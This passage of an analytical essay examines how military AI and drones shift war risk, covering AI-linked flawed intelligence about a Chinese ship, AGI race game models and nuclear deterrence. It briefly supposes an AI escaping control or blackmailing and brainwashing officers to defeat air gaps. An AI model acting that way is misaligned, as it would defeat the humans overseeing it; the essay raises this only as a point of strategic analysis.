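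CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since a government can respond to the boarding of its ship with protests or many forms of retaliation short of war. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The sources' account of the error is detailed and plausible, but the public record does not show how close American forces came to boarding the ship or what Beijing would have done.

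*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) emphasises that the chatbot involved in the mistake was under direct human supervision throughout. People supervise such systems less well than they may think. Defense One (2026) reported research from the Wharton business school that found people who use chatbots spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the chatbot's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Requiring a person to approve each decision would not have helped much here, because the people who approved the operation were reading a false report. CNN found that the American armed forces and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-produced information.

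False intelligence about Chinese cargo predates AI chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks while the governments argued, and inspectors in Saudi Arabia eventually found none of the chemicals. The error damaged relations, but the governments had time to arrange an inspection. In 2026, officials found the mistake when aircraft were already in the air. They were in a hurry partly because the United States was at war in the region, but an AI tool that turns raw intelligence into a finished report so quickly also leaves people less time to question it.

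A telephone call to Beijing might not have settled the matter either. The Chinese government could have found out what was on the ship, but it would have denied that nuclear parts were aboard even if they were, so American officials would have had little reason to believe the denial. This is the problem of private information that Fearon described, and here a chatbot's error had created the dispute.

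## Whether AI makes war and competition cheaper or costlier

AI affects both the cost of fighting a war and the cost of competing in peacetime. The cost of fighting consists of lost lives, weapons and wrecked cities. The cost of competing consists of the money rivals spend to keep up with each other, the risks they take to move faster, and the damage to their own politics. AI could make fighting cheaper and competition more expensive at the same time, which would be the most dangerous combination for peace.

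The danger comes from the bargaining range, whose width equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Suppose war would cost each state 0.1 of the prize, so the range is 0.2 wide. Now suppose that peace is costly too, because each state has to spend *k* on the race with the other, and that a war would end the race. Peace is then worth k less to each side than before, and the range narrows to

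a + b − 2k.

If k is 0.04, the range is 0.12 wide. If cheap drones then halve the cost of war to 0.05 for each side, the range narrows to 0.02.

Two governments that agree about their relative strength can still find a settlement in such a narrow range, but a small misjudgment could prevent one. If A rates its own chance of winning 0.1 higher than B does, they can still settle when the range is 0.12 wide, but not when it is 0.02. A lower cost of war also makes first-strike advantages and shifts in power more dangerous, because smaller ones can outweigh that cost. More people could die as a result, even if each war killed fewer. If AI halved the deaths in an average war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

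The price of a weapon alone is a poor guide to the cost of a war. Country A lowers its costs by replacing pilots with drones, but if country B has drones too, and they kill more of A's infantry, A's costs may end up higher than before.

### What lowers the cost of fighting and what raises it

The most obvious saving comes from replacing crews with machines. Hinote and Ryan (2024) quote Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, as saying that expendable systems are "less expensive, put fewer people in the line of fire" and are easier to update. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of such drones orders of magnitude below that of today's purpose-built military platforms. Older drones were already cheaper than comparable crewed aircraft. An MC-12 reconnaissance plane costs $17 million and a Predator drone just over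 $4 million (Lin-Greenberg, *Wargame of Drones*, 2022), although drones also need support staff and bases on the ground.

AI may also make cyber operations cheaper. CNAS (2025) argues that these operations are limited today by the time skilled people need to plan them well in advance, and that sufficiently capable AI could remove this limit. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people and concluded that the agents make offensive cyber operations possible for novices. A government can also deny a cyber attack more easily than an air raid, which makes the attack less politically risky. But a cyber attack sometimes replaces a more violent one. After Iran shot down an American naval drone in 2019, the United States retaliated with a cyber attack instead of bombs.

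War becomes costlier again when the enemy has the same tools. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, describes a "mass effect" in which an army has to concentrate troops and vehicles to take ground, but doing so on a battlefield full of cheap drones gets them killed. Units therefore have to disperse, gather briefly to take an objective, and disperse again. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, agrees that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to concentrate forces, but argues that drone swarms could restore the offensive if commanders had a clear concept for using them. A government that accepted this argument would have more reason to expect a quick and cheap victory.

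AI also increases the potential losses from war. An economy that depends on a few enormous data centres gives an enemy more to destroy, as Iran's bombing of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf suggested. The flash war between automated forces that Brundage fears would add to these losses. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) examines how people can keep control of fighting at machine speed. However, such losses deter only governments that foresee them. Leaders who expect a limited strike will base their decision on the smaller losses they expect, even if a long war follows.

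### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the report's predictions about which side AI will favour in each.

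RAND's analysts argue that AI favours quantity over quality. They use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War in which a force's strength equals the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. In one example, 300 autonomous jets, each able to destroy nine enemies for every loss, face 950 simpler drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win, with about 300 left. The nine-to-one ratio comes from Germany's Me 262 jet and the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and the analysts think it is about the largest advantage in quality anyone could have over a sophisticated opponent.

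Larger forces have beaten higher-quality ones before, but they usually cost more. AI could change that because robotic aircraft need no cockpits, life support or pilot training. China's crewed J-20 fighter costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a drone similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would, so 950 of these drones would cost about two thirds as much as 300 J-20s. The square law, under which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, assumes that every aircraft can engage any enemy aircraft. If short range or a lack of airfields forces the drones to arrive a few at a time, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. If each jet counts as nine drones, the jets then have the stronger force, by 2,700 to 950.

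AI may help forces hide as much as it helps their enemies find them. The report describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, produce fake radio traffic and move troops while satellites are out of view. The enemy then has to combine data from many sensors, a problem that is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every case quickly. This supports the claim less than it seems to, since an approximate answer is often good enough to aim a missile. The report's other argument, that even a superintelligence can't analyse information it doesn't have, is more convincing.

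The report expects that even with AI, armies will probably keep a mix of central and local control, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them, because headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not. In cyber conflict, attackers now have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw, but AI could help defenders by removing flaws before anyone uses the software. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* similarly expects AI to help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. The AI systems that guard a network would also become targets.

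These predictions have mixed implications for peace. Better hiding makes a disarming surprise attack harder, and better cyber defence removes one reason to strike early. But armies that are good at deception are also harder for other governments to assess, so governments could disagree more about who would win. Cheap drones, meanwhile, narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, which makes such disagreements more likely to prevent a deal. All of these predictions are uncertain. *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a study for the British government by Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), lists deep uncertainty about the effects of military AI among its most important findings.

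### Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine has been the largest test of cheap drones so far. RAND describes them as a potentially sustainable complement to artillery in long wars because they cost so little. A small drone steered through an onboard camera costs roughly $500. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets, so each hit costs about $1,250 to $2,500 in drones. Even so, they found that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

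The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that Russia had suffered about 950,000 casualties in its war with Ukraine, including up to 250,000 dead, and Ukraine about 400,000. Artillery, mines and Russia's tolerance for losses explain many of these casualties, so the figures do not measure the effect of drones. But they show that a war fought with cheap weapons can still cause enormous losses. Drones may even have prolonged the war, since they make it hard to take ground without heavy losses and both sides can afford to keep producing them.

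AI made it easier to find targets in the American air war on Iran in 2026. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, finds that narrow AI systems for intelligence, targeting and logistics significantly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes. The systems did not bring strategic success or fundamentally change how the United States fights, and its drones still need a good deal of attention from pilots. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla 2026) also describes the war as a strategic failure of air power. There is little public evidence on whether easier targeting made Washington more willing to start the war. It could have that effect on a government that saw how easily it could bomb an enemy and overestimated what the bombing would achieve.

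### Whether drones make governments readier to fight

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a RAND dissertation, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It suggests that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chances of success, reducing the economic costs of fighting and increasing its political benefits. Each of these effects is uncertain and would be marginal. The dissertation also reports that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a proposed military intervention. The model implies that the United States should seek technology that helps it win and mobilise cheaply, because this would make its promises to defend other countries more credible. It also implies that the United States should put less emphasis on cutting the economic costs of fighting.

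Research on Americans at first suggested that drones make force more popular. In an early experiment that Lawfare described, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh recruited 1,248 people online and gave each a hypothetical news story to test how support for force depended on the use of drones, the chance of success and the likelihood of civilian deaths. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke argued that drone strikes should be more popular than operations with ground troops because they reduce the risks to soldiers and civilians.

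But people who read that a president has sent drones may infer that the mission was too dangerous for troops. If so, they and the people who read about ground troops are judging different operations as well as different weapons. McDonald and Walsh (2020) removed this clue in three new experiments by telling participants that the weather had determined the choice. Support for the two kinds of attack no longer differed, and the entry on *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* in FORRT's catalogue of replications records a failure to reproduce the original finding.

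According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the other experiments rely almost entirely on American respondents and often involve "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. The evidence that drones make the public more warlike is therefore weak. Drones may influence leaders more than voters, since leaders get the blame for casualties. Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents and national security officials were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft.

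His own experiments examine how officers respond when an enemy shoots down a drone. He ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience, in teams of three to five. In each game, an invented country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally, and the team had 30 minutes to plan a response. He told four randomly chosen teams that the aircraft was a drone and the other three that it was a crewed plane whose four crew members had died.

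All three teams with crewed aircraft proposed military strikes, while none of the four drone teams did. One drone team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Seven games is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that all three teams proposing strikes were in the crewed group.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Russia's behaviour in 2015 fits this pattern. It publicly ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October, but when Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

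The games involved only American participants and a single unarmed drone, and Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses mount. In another of his wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected little retaliation. Dizikes (2025) reports in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that Lin-Greenberg's later book describes a "moral hazard", in which leaders who see drones as cheap get into more confrontations. About 100 countries now have access to military drones. Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, summarises a talk in which Lin-Greenberg predicted more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

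Nobody has measured both effects well enough to say which is larger. If drones triple the number of incidents, the chance that an incident leads to war must fall by more than two thirds for the overall risk to decline. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found also depends on the victim losing only a machine, so it doesn't apply when the drones themselves kill people.

### The costs of competing

The most visible cost of competing is money. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs projected that private investment in AI would reach $200 billion a year, and in 2025 four American companies alone spent more than that, mostly on data centres. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But data centres, unlike missiles, earn money from customers, and companies would build many of them even if the United States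 and China were friends, so only the spending beyond that is a cost of international rivalry.

Brundage and the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues both suggest that rivals may also give up safety. This loss is harder to see than spending. An AI that escapes control would harm other countries too, so a government that counts only its own losses will accept too much risk. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would push states to build superintelligence before anyone had worked out how to control it.

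They also expect racing to damage politics at home. Those who controlled a superintelligence would gain as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, and the public would have no say in a fast, secret project. They think a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was supposed to defend. Fear of a rival already affects domestic politics in a milder way, because it gives opponents of regulation a convenient argument. For example, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China."

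### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models how two countries could both race even though both would prefer to slow down. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and take less care. One of them is certain to get AGI first and receives a benefit A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

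The following payoffs assume that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates alone | 7 for the faster country, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster country, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, because 7 beats 6 and 5 beats 3. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although they could have had 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country prefers to go slowly if its rival does (6 beats 5) but still accelerates if its rival does (3 beats 1). Both outcomes are then stable, and the result depends on what each country expects of the other. The switch happens at the point where c equals the expected gain from accelerating alone,

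(0.5 − x)(A − B),

which is 2 in this example.

In a longer version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn income from ordinary AI in the meantime. AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p. If each country commits to one pace for good, going slowly together is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is a country's income per round if both go slowly and F is its income if it accelerates alone. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a high p makes cooperation easier, because the income matters more when AGI is far off. But a high p helps only if C is larger than F, so that going slowly pays better in the meantime. AI companies with better models usually attract more customers, which suggests that F is larger. In that case, a long wait for AGI makes cooperation harder.

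The threat of retaliation can help keep both countries from accelerating. Suppose each country promises to go slowly until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. With c still at 1, let each country earn 1 per round if both go slowly and 0.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 1.5. A permanent commitment to go slowly would not be stable with these numbers, but the threat keeps both countries slow as long as AGI has less than an even chance of arriving in any one round. If the chance is higher, the countries expect too little future income for the threat to work. The threat also fails if neither country can see what the other is doing.

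The model's most important assumption is that both countries bear the full cost c as soon as either accelerates. Once a rival accelerates, going slowly brings no extra safety, so accelerating is always the best reply. Suppose instead that catastrophe follows only if the country that gets AGI first had accelerated. With A, B and x unchanged, going slowly together becomes stable when c exceeds about 2.7. When c exceeds 8, each country does better to go slowly whatever its rival does, so a government that expected an accident to do that much harm would have a reason to slow down alone.

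The model also assumes that both countries agree about the risk. If one believes c is 1 and the other believes it is 3, the first will accelerate and the second, expecting this, will follow. Restraint works in the one-round game only if both governments are worried enough and each knows that the other is.

### Sabotage, trust and a moratorium

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, gives the United States and China the harsher option of sabotaging each other. In his first game, cooperation yields the most economic growth for both, but the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time from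 misuse, misalignment or the spread of the technology.

Repetition therefore makes matters worse in Root's games but can support restraint in those of Abraham and colleagues. Game theory allows both results, because countries that meet repeatedly can punish cheating but can also go on hurting each other indefinitely. Root's first result depends on the saboteur gaining more than it loses, which might not happen if the victim could retaliate in kind, or if the saboteur lost a valuable customer when its rival's economy suffered.

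Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma. They accept two assumptions that supporters of racing usually make, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. If both are true, an American project would threaten China's nuclear deterrent, and China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. In their view, the United States could avoid this danger only if China failed to understand the stakes, which contradicts the second assumption; if the project stayed secret, which is probably impossible on such a scale; or if China thought it could win the race, in which case the United States might lose.

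A state that got through this period would still have to control a system that could defeat a superpower, and then prevent its own government from abusing that system. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the other to. The payoffs have the same pattern as those in the table for c = 3.

This argument works best against people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to increase military power gradually has less reason to fear a sudden defeat or an attack on data centres. Katzke and Futerman do not object to ordinary technological competition, and they take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A government that considered it very unlikely, and was sure its rival would race, could still decide to race. Their hope for a verified agreement depends partly on superintelligence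 projects being easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the companies pursuing superintelligence also sell their models to the public and train them in the same kinds of data centres.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. In their model, each of two states either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains over the loser (W), how bad a catastrophe would be (C), and how uncertain it is that superintelligence can be built. They measure C against the benefit of a safe victory, which they set at 1.

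If C is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it is low, both race, especially when they are almost level. In some intermediate cases, both prefer a joint pause, but each would race if it expected the other to. In others, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. An American government with a lead of seven or eight months could therefore rationally pause, only to find that China kept racing. Pausing is rational in more cases when the winner would gain a smaller advantage or when there is more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

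The assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe matters a great deal. In the simplest case, the laggard is certain to lose if both states pause and certain to win if it alone races, and losing is worth nothing. If a safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so the laggard will pause only if C is above about 5.7. If the risk is 5 per cent instead, C has to be above 19. Roussel and colleagues base their figure on surveys of AI researchers. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent but that estimates for a wider range of catastrophes are much higher.

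The paper also argues that governments are moving closer to a moratorium because people increasingly fear a loss of control. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and 64 per cent of Americans in one poll opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But American polls are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and leaders can share these fears and still race. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. This is a reason to check how the conclusion changes with different numbers, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

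A state may also have options besides racing and pausing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, whoever leads it, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In the game models, this would make losing the race less harmful and so weaken the incentive to race. It might not reassure rivals, though, since a country that is hard to hurt can also attack more safely.

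### Abundance, information and monitoring

AI could also promote peace by making countries richer. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. If two rivals share in this growth and a war would interrupt it, both have more to lose from fighting, and the bargaining range widens. Conquest may also become less attractive. Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that advanced economies depend less on land and minerals, which an army can seize, and more on skills and finance, which it can't easily take.

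Norman Angell made a similar argument in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He had a good case that conquest would not make the victor richer, but governments still went to war in 1914. Growth can make two rival states richer, but it can't make each stronger than the other, and it would not settle who should govern Taiwan. If most of the growth went to the leader in AI, it could even make war more likely by speeding up the shift in power.

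A stronger argument that AI could discourage war is that it provides better information, at least about troops and equipment. Lin-Greenberg describes a theory of "deterrence by detection" that Thomas Mahnken, Travis Sharp and Grace Kim proposed in 2020. Drones watching a border can reveal an enemy's preparations early enough for the defender to strengthen its position, and an enemy that expects this has less to gain from a surprise attack. AI can help by searching far more images than human analysts could. But AI also helps armies produce decoys, and drones can't reveal how capable a rival's newest AI model is.

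Monitoring might also make agreements easier, for instance if AI could search satellite images and electricity records for signs of a hidden data centre. In all the games that Abraham and colleagues analysed, a country wants to accelerate if it thinks its rival will, so proof of the rival's restraint is valuable. But in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a country would still accelerate even if it could watch its rival perfectly. Monitoring helps when the game continues long enough for countries to punish cheating, or when both already fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.

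## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons could make a war far more destructive than most disputes are worth, and so far this has helped keep the major powers from fighting each other directly. A state that could use AI to escape nuclear retaliation would no longer face that danger, and might come close to a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon, whose theory of bargaining explains why destructive wars are avoidable, thinks AI is very unlikely to make such an escape possible.

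### How North Korea deters the United States

North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and 7 per cent of the United States', and its economy is tiny compared with either. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, Fearon observes that before nuclear weapons such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined major power, unless another major power protected it. Today North Korea is fairly safe from invasion without such an ally. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they don't help it depose Kim Jong Un as long as enough North Korean weapons would survive an attack to destroy some cities in return. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after a first strike a secure second strike.

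Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Economic size used to matter for defence because a larger economy could pay for a stronger army. On this view, even an AI boom that made one country many times richer would not let it conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

Nuclear states can still have crises. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose each side values avoiding nuclear war at 100. A government that values the disputed issue at *v* should accept a risk of at most *v*/100 to get its way. If Kim values his survival in power at 50 and an invader values removing him at 5, Kim will accept a risk of up to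 50 per cent and the invader only 5 per cent, so Kim wins even though his state is weaker.

### The claim that AI could end this

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of advantage that a state might gain from AI-designed "superweapons". (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.) "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its opponents even though their nuclear weapons still worked. It could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices or new kinds of drone. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the nuclear deterrent as well, for example by revealing the location of every submarine and mobile launcher. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect superintelligence to speed up all military invention, so the decisive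 weapon may be one that nobody has yet imagined, and they compare its owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

To gain a strategic monopoly through AI, a country would have to be able to defeat a rival's second strike. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three ways to do this: destroying the rival's weapons before launch, disabling the networks that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles. The country's lead in AI would also have to last until it had built the necessary hardware, and its leaders would have to trust an untested plan.

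They would need a great deal of trust. Suppose a successful strike is worth G to the attacker and retaliation would cost it L. If the strike succeeds with probability p, it is worth attempting only if

p > L / (L + G).

If losing several cities would be 99 times as bad as victory would be good, a first strike makes sense only if its chance of complete success exceeds 99 per cent. An attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers would have only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. To reach 99 per cent overall, it would need about a 99.98 per cent chance against each one. In practice the chances would not be independent. A method that finds one submarine may find the whole fleet, but a single software fault could also ruin the strike.

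### Fearon's reply

Fearon first objects to the way people argue about superintelligence. If a sceptic proposes an "air gap" (disconnecting military networks from all outside networks), someone will reply that the AI could blackmail or brainwash the officers who run them. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He admits he has no defence against mind control, but adds that nuclear deterrence might not be among the top five problems in a world that had it. He finds it more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

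If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI could not predict the choice, because it would have no information about the result until the order goes out. A submarine captain could choose patrol areas the same way. But randomisation protects only against prediction, and would not stop a sensor from detecting the submarine.

The complexity of a disarming strike is a broader obstacle. The strike has to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at almost the same moment, which takes thousands of uncertain steps. Automation removes some human errors but adds hardware and software that can also fail.

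Nobody can rehearse such a strike against the real target. A first strike happens only once, so an AI could not learn from its mistakes as it could when managing air traffic every day. AI might produce better simulations, but Fearon points out that it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or just misleading. This is his most persuasive argument, because it applies however clever the AI is. Governments have used untested weapons before, including the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, whose design had never been fully tested. But if that bomb had failed, the United States would have lost only a bomb and some secrets, whereas a failed first strike could lead to retaliation that destroys several of the attacker's cities.

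The weaker state can also make the attacker's task harder, often without advanced AI. It can use decoys to multiply the targets, and air gaps and printed tables of random codes to protect its orders. If its missiles could no longer get through, it could turn to other means of delivery. Russia's fears about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances. A desperate government could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there.

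Some of these remedies would be dangerous. Thieves or an accident could set off a bomb hidden in a foreign city, and its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent. Fearon acknowledges that trying to restore a weakened deterrent would bring new risks and expense. His argument gives good reason to think that deterrence would survive, but not that it would be as safe as it is now.

### Submarines

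Missile submarines are the hardest part of most large arsenals to destroy. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies search for submarines mostly by sound. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. AI might improve the search by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of the wakes submarines leave on the surface.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, doubts that better software can fully make up for quieter submarines. A detector sensitive enough to pick up a faint signal also gives more false alarms. If ten submarines were hidden in an ocean divided into 100,000 patches, a detector that found all ten but wrongly flagged one empty patch in a thousand would produce about 110 alarms, 100 of them false. An attacker would have to check or bomb all 110 locations before any submarine could fire, and the defender could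 add decoys.

Stefanick expects new sensors to help protect missile submarines more than threaten them, because a navy can install and maintain equipment more easily near its own coast than in distant waters. Russia and China already keep their missile submarines in defended areas close to home. The United States would probably have to send attack submarines into those areas to find them, and it had only 50 in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. He concludes that the missile submarines of all three countries will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

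In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) similarly concludes that, of the technologies he examined, only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, could improve submarine detection, and he calls the advances evolutionary. In an earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he said that quantum sensors do not address the present limits on detection, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances. His judgement of AI is limited because it rests on unclassified research, and a navy that made a breakthrough would have strong reasons to hide it.

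Other analysts are less confident. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looked ahead to the 2050s, warned that hiding missile submarines might become an "insuperable" task. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* advises the United States to assume that drones will eventually be able to track its submarines, though it admits that such drones still need better power supplies and sonar. One side has also held a temporary advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, it was never good enough at this to carry out a disarming strike.

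### Launchers, command systems and missile defence

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which are probably easier to find than submarines. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and that China's parades provide pictures of the launchers for training an AI. He thinks AI could make the area an attacker has to search and bomb orders of magnitude smaller.

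Crews can use simple countermeasures, such as hiding launchers under netting, moving them at night or building decoys. They can also drive faster. An intercontinental missile takes up to half an hour to arrive. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres if the terrain allows. Doubling its speed would quadruple that area. But speed would help much less against an attacker that could watch the truck continuously and redirect its missiles in flight. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) finds that new technologies could help states both track mobile forces and protect them.

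An attack on command systems would not need to find every weapon, and Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible role for AI because cyber operations could delay or block an order to retaliate. But the American command system has more than 150 components, some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, and an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery. Fearon adds that the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Retaliation may not require surviving leaders either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. A cyber attack would therefore be more useful for delaying retaliation during a first strike than as a substitute for one.

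Missile defence has to stop any missiles that survive a first strike. The defender has less than half an hour to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and to tell warheads from decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could help identify decoys and design better interceptors, but it would need reliable data on the decoys, and rivals can hide them or stage misleading tests.

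### Geist on combining sensor data

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that better sensors and faster computers can't provide total awareness of an enemy's forces. To track hidden weapons, an attacker has to work out which sonar echoes, radar returns and intercepted signals come from the same object. Suppose two satellite images each show n trucks that look alike. There are

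n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1

ways to match the trucks in one image with those in the other. For ten trucks that is about 3.6 million, and for 20 it is more than two billion billion. Efficient methods can still find the best match between two images. With three or more, the problem becomes NP-hard, like the one in RAND's analysis of deception, and an enemy can use decoys to make the hard cases more common.

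More computing power also can't replace missing evidence, as Geist pointed out in an interview carried by the Missouri radio station KBIA (2023). If no sensor has picked up any trace of a launcher, an AI can only guess where it is.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that attempts to infer the limits of AI from computational complexity ignore extra computing resources and the large gains that a small advantage in intelligence might bring. But approximate answers are riskier in a disarming strike than in aiming a single missile, because one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. On land, an attacker that tracked every truck continuously would not need to match separate images.

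Geist also expects AI to make deception more effective, and he thinks AI "fog of war machines" could protect deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who list these machines among the superweapons that might undermine deterrence. Both could be right, because deception can discourage a first strike by hiding a retaliatory force or make one easier by hiding preparations for an attack.

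### Whether a lead could last long enough

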